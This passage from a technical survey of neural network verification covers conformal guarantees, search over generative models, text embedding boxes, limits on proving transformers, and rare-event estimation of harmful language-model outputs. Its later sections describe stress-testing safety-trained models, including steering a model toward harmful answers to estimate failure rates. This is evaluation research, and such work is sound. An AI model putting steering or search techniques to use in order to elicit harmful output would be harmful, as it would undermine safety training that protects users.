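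That 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a lower figure. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a guarantee with two levels. If the threshold is the ℓ-th smallest score, then with a confidence of at least

1 − betacdf₁₋ε(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

over the draw of the calibration set, a new score stays within the threshold with a probability above 1 − ε. Here betacdf is the cumulative beta distribution, evaluated at 1 − ε. If the threshold is the largest score, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is the calculation for a run of clean samples again.

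NNV3, the latest version of the Vanderbilt verifier, uses this method for networks that are too large for its ordinary proofs. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the steps:

1. The tool first searches at random for a counterexample.
2. If it finds none, it builds a simpler model of the network, for which it can compute a set containing every possible output.
3. It measures the model's errors on the calibration set and uses them to enlarge the output set.
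4. It reports that the property holds if the enlarged set contains no forbidden output.

The simpler model must be accurate, because large errors make the enlarged set too big to prove anything. Earlier work trained a small ReLU network as the model, which becomes impractical when many inputs vary. Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with a block that needs no extra training and confines the original network's output to a convex shape around sampled outputs.

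NNV3's guarantee in the published experiment was that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the output for a new input lies in the enlarged set with a probability of at least 99.9%. This took 9,230 calibration samples per property, the number the formula requires when the threshold is the second-largest score. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 to test three of the 72 properties of a small object detector. It reported that all three held, taking about two minutes for each. The researchers present this as a demonstration that the method is feasible, but three properties are too few to show how often it succeeds.

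Coverage of 99.9% still permits one violation in every 1,000 inputs. For a camera that sends 30 images per second, that could mean a violation about every 33 seconds, if the images came from the distribution the tester sampled. Raising coverage to 99.9999% would require about 9.2 million calibration samples.

An ordinary proof and a conformal result can look the same in a tool's output. NNV3 reports both as "UNSAT", meaning it found no overlap with the forbidden outputs, but only the ordinary proof covers every input. This difference may have mattered in the 2025 competition, where NNV used both kinds of method. On one image benchmark, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the tools disagreed on at least 19. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which of NNV's methods produced those answers. If they were conformal results, the counterexamples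 would not necessarily make them wrong, provided the report stated the coverage, confidence and sampling distribution along with the verdict.

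## Where do large, unstructured input spaces limit the method?

A tester can attach a confidence level to a run of random tests only after choosing where to draw the inputs from. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because upper and lower limits on five numbers describe the whole input region. Photographs and text raise three difficulties: the input space is too big to cover, nobody can formally describe the inputs that matter, and the networks people most want to check are too large to verify. A method that eases one difficulty often does not help with the other two.

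### The size of the space

Kaulen and colleagues list how many input numbers can vary in each benchmark of the 2025 competition. Five of the benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Task | Varying inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small colour photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million |
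| TinyImageNet | Classifying slightly larger photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying ordinary photographs | about 150,000 | 138 million |

The figure for VGGNet16 is a maximum, since some of its properties let only a single pixel change.

Nobody can test every input in the larger spaces. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-100 image may stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² (about 10¹⁴⁶⁶) images to test. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Testing all these prompts at a million runs per second would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

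By this count, the space of prompts is far smaller than the space of images, but it is harder to search because gradients work better on images. Suppose that moving any one of an image's 3,072 values by one brightness level raises or lowers a classifier's margin by 0.01, depending on the direction. Moving all of them in random directions typically changes the margin by about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.6. PGD moves each value in the direction that lowers the margin, so the margin falls by 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31. This advantage over random search grows with the number of values in the input.

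Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be changed by one brightness level. The model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and a prompt can only contain the embeddings of real tokens. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the margin is e² − 1, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 3, 2 and −3. The search starts at the token with embedding 3, where the margin is 8 and the slope is 6.

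| Replacement | Margin predicted from the slope | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| −3 | −28 | 8 |

The replacement that looks best by far has no effect. A search that could move e freely would find a violation at e = 0, but no token has that embedding.

Gradients still help with text, because one calculation can rank every possible single-token replacement, about 500,000 of them for a ten-token prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built two searches on this idea. One scores every token at every position separately, based on its average effect. The other changes one token at a time and computes a new gradient for each change. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because effects that depend on combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. For example, if an output appears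 only when the last two tokens are identical, no token by itself makes the output more or less likely, so separate scores are useless.

### Regions that nobody can write down

A property needs an input region, but nobody can write down the region that contains every picture of a stop sign. If one photograph shows the sign on the left against a dark wall and another shows it on the right against a bright sky, the smallest box containing both also contains every image whose pixel values lie between theirs, and almost all of these are noise. After a few hundred varied photographs, nearly every pixel's range would run from black to white, and the box would contain pictures of cats. Any one of those pictures would refute the candidate property that the network classifies every image in the box as a stop sign.

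A small box around a single photograph avoids this problem, and verifiers can often prove or disprove the resulting property. However, a proof for that box doesn't cover the next photograph the camera takes. Similarly, none of Geng and colleagues' boxes around training digits contained a test image.

Even a small box contains images that no camera would produce. In the competition benchmark MetaRoom, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The camera's position is a single number, but the benchmark turns this into a box by recording the lowest and highest that each of 5,376 pixel values reaches during the movement. A proof for the box covers every camera position in the range, but a counterexample may combine one pixel from the start of the movement with another from the end, which no single position would give. A tester can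 check for realistic violations by rendering images along the movement, varying only the camera's position.

Whether an unrealistic counterexample matters depends on who controls the input. Someone who can edit the image file can submit the counterexample exactly as the search found it. If every image comes straight from a camera, investigating it may only waste an engineer's time.

### Searching through a generative model

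*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) keeps the search close to realistic images by placing a generative model in front of the network under test. A generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers, its latent inputs, into an image resembling its training data. Falsifiers and verifiers can then treat the two networks as one and search the latent inputs instead of the pixels.

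The study used two data sets, 93 generative models and seven tools (four attacks and three verifiers). The first data set, FashionMNIST, contains small pictures of clothing, and 91 of the models are for this data set. One of its 20 properties is that whenever the classifier predicts "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". The second data set contains the camera images used to train DroNet, and its ten steering properties come from the DNNF experiments.

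Attacks on the clothing classifier that used no generative model produced counterexamples that looked like random noise. With a generative model that had only two latent inputs, most counterexamples somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals, but PGD found them in 71 of 100 runs instead of 85.

Toledo and colleagues also scored how realistic each image was by passing it through a larger generative model, trained to reproduce clothing pictures, and comparing the result with the original. The median score was below 0.1 when the search didn't use a generative model and above 0.6 when it did. But the generated counterexamples tended to score higher than genuine test pictures, so a high score probably reflects how easily such models can reproduce an image, as well as how realistic it is.

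On DroNet, they ran PGD five times on each property. For generative models, they tried a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

| Search over | Successful runs, out of 50 | Properties refuted, out of 10 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
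| All images | 50 | 10 | 321 s |
| Images from the VAE | 28 | 6 | 146 s |
| Images from the GAN | 9 | 2 | 259 s |

The generated images contained roads, trees and horizon lines, though the VAE's were blurry and the GAN's had fewer recognisable road features.

A poor generative model can't make a true property of the original network appear false, because the tester can run the original network on any generated image to confirm a violation. The model's errors do affect how relevant the counterexamples are and which inputs a proof covers. If the model never generates snow-covered roads, the search cannot find a violation on one, and a proof would not cover them. For at least four of the ten DroNet properties, the result changed with the generative model.

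Proofs therefore need more cautious interpretation than counterexamples here. On the clothing classifier, none of the three verifiers could prove any property over all images. With the generative model placed in front of the classifier, nnenum reported 25 proofs in 100 runs, including repeated runs on the same property. Those proofs hold only for images that the generative model can produce from two numbers, which surely leaves out many real clothes. Toledo and colleagues note that such proofs would be useful only if the generative model represents the real inputs faithfully.

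The limits on the latent inputs can leave out more images. Training pushes each latent input toward a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the clothing experiment limited each to values between −3 and 3. With two independent inputs, these limits include 99.5% of what the model would normally generate. With the 512 latent inputs of the DroNet models, the same limits would include only about 25%, because every input has to stay within its limits at once.

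Some competition benchmarks have few varying inputs because they use the same construction. In cGAN, one network generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates that distance from the image. The only inputs that vary are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier can search this five-dimensional space thoroughly, but a proof covers only scenes that the first network generates.

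### Sentences as points in a box

The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to text by moving the problem from sentences to embeddings. Its two small classifiers address two safety questions. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can disclose that it is a machine. The other concerns medical questions, where bad advice could do harm. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's authors built each property as follows:

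1. They took a sentence from the class the network should recognise and made variants with the same meaning. They changed characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences.
2. They used Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, to turn each variant into an embedding, which in this benchmark has 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box containing all these embeddings.
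4. The property states that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

This gives a verifier a well-defined region and a tiny network with 128 hidden neurons, which helps explain why α,β-CROWN could prove or refute every property. It refuted 60% of them, even though the networks' training had included PGD searches inside such boxes.

A refutation is weaker evidence when the counterexample is a point in a box in embedding space, because that point may not match any sentence. The box contains infinitely many points, and each sentence accounts for only one. If the variants of a sentence lay along a diagonal of a two-dimensional box, the other two corners would be far from all of them. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, and PGD often ends at one. Researchers call this mismatch between sentences and regions the embedding gap.

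The gap also weakens the proofs. A proof covers every variant used to draw the box and any other sentence whose embedding falls inside it. A new rewording may fall outside the box, even if a person would see no difference in meaning. The proof also covers only the small classifier, so it gives no protection when Sentence-BERT maps a sentence to an unexpected part of the embedding space.

Before calling a verifier, a tester should run the classifier on the variants and on a fresh set of rewordings. Someone can then read and judge any sentence that fails. If the only failures are points in the box that match no sentence, the box may be too large, and narrowing it may make more sense than retraining the classifier.

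### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted average of information from different tokens. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores s1, s2, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + …)

These weights are hard to bound tightly. Suppose there are two tokens with values 10 and 11, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the weighted average between 10.27 and 10.73. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent, so it allows both to be 0.27 or both to be 0.73. Its limits on the average are about 5.6 and 15.4, a range 21 times too wide, and later layers enlarge the error.

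Researchers in the 2025 competition tested proofs on small vision transformers, which are image classifiers that apply attention to patches of an image instead of words. These networks had two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and the properties let each pixel value change by one brightness level. Because transformers are so difficult to verify, the benchmark used deliberately shallow and narrow networks and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component. The networks classified only about 60% of unchanged images correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a modest language model, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many.

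Researchers are still working on proofs for transformers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aim for tighter analysis, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) addresses the attention mechanism. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates types of transformer to simpler mathematical machines whose behaviour is well understood. Its subtitle describes this as a step towards verifying large language models.

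Memory is a further obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of about a billion weights, which took 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Splitting the work across two processors halved the memory on each. In deeper networks, however, this form of splitting used cruder bounds inside the divided layers, and the final bounds for a six-layer digit classifier moved by up to 792. A proof attempt that fits in memory can therefore still end with bounds too loose to be useful. Another form of splitting left the bounds unchanged and produced a complete proof for a CIFAR-100 network, but it reduced peak memory by only 34–39% in their tests.

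Other work concerns the text that a model generates. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which systematically explores a system's possible steps, and *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models. For a fixed prompt, a program can in principle follow the possible responses token by token and add up their probabilities. If the responses examined so far account for 90% of the total probability, and the harmful ones among them account for 0.1% of the total probability, then the probability of a harmful response is between 0.1% and 10.1%. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion two-token responses, and the result applies to only one prompt.

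### Estimating how often a language model fails

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes with a softmax. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text is a possible response unless the software removes unlikely tokens. The property "the model never gives a harmful answer to this prompt" is therefore false, which we can tell without testing, and it is more useful to ask how often the model gives a harmful answer.

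Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how misleading a single test can be. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their safety training. For each request, they first took the response produced by always choosing the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random responses and used another model to judge whether each was harmful.

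| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could account for some of the increase. If the judge flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. A person should therefore read the rare responses that decide the result, just as a tester reruns a counterexample.

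Drawing 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal values towards harmful answers, draw responses from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of x under the original model, and q(x) is the probability of x under the unsafe version. Suppose harmful responses occur once in 100,000 samples from the original model and once in 100 from the unsafe version, and each has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 1/1,000. A thousand samples from the unsafe version then contain about ten harmful responses, so the weighted average is about 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

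The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They can still be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original gives. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

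Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a method that does not need an unsafe version. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights of those that remain so that each group's total weight stays the same.

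For example, the method might start with 100 unfinished responses, each with weight 0.01, of which two look promising. It might then continue with 50 copies of those two, each with weight 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 responses drawn from the other 98, each with weight 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the promising copies and none of the others end in a harmful answer, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, though a bad grouping makes individual estimates less reliable. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which repeatedly proposes an edit to a response and accepts or rejects it.

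These methods estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare response. Wu and Hilton instead drew prompts at random and estimated how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare token. They always took the most likely token, so only the input was random. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or random English words, with each token drawn independently.

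The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the true probabilities and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no instance of the target token. Both methods that combined gradient-guided search with importance sampling beat a method that used only the model's internal values.

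That method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final internal values on n random prompts instead of searching for a prompt. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent.

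Wu and Hilton give a case where estimating a probability without finding a counterexample is the only practical option. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so a falsifier would fail. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the chosen output's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

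Later work on the same models shows how much the comparison depends on scoring. Wu and Hilton's score couldn't handle an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a score that doesn't need this adjustment. They found that the searches over prompts often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because the searches found no prompt that produced those tokens.

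Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with probability one in a billion, for example, can consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred. The method searches the model's internal values, where it can use gradients and make small changes, and moves towards the target token one step at a time. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A team looking for catastrophic failures may prefer that bias. As with safeNLP, the internal values the new method finds need not match any real prompt.

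None of this work yet provides a safety estimate for a deployed chatbot with unknown users. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic, since a developer could block a single dangerous token, while the failures people fear involve long responses or actions. Experiments with fixed prompts use realistic models and full responses, but someone has to choose the prompts.

### Is filtering most useful here, or least informative?

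Some evidence suggests that filtering is most useful for large input spaces, because broad candidates there are usually false and quickly refuted. In two cases, search alone was enough to reject most of the candidates, without any proof. On DroNet, a network too large for the verifiers in the study, PGD refuted all ten properties in every run, typically in about five minutes. For Llama-3.1-8B, repeated sampling found a flagged response to 74% of the requests.

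The opposing view is that filtering is least informative here, because the candidate properties that pass the tests remain unproved. For 26% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave no flagged response in 10,000 random samples. For each of those requests, the 95% confidence upper bound on the rate of flagged responses is about 0.03%. At that rate, a request sent a million times would produce about 300 flagged responses.

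A search can rule out many candidate properties, but a high count can be misleading. Some candidates fail only because their input region includes noise, in which case the counterexample mainly shows that the region was badly chosen. Ruling out a candidate also doesn't always save verifier time. People usually don't attempt proofs for large language models, so testing candidates on these models is useful only for the failures it reveals.

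The second view is stronger for properties that the search fails to refute, especially when the team has narrowed the region to realistic inputs. The search through the VAE's images found no counterexamples to four of the DroNet properties. Toledo and colleagues had already dropped the verifiers from that experiment because the tools could not handle networks of this size, so the four properties remained neither proved nor refuted for those images.
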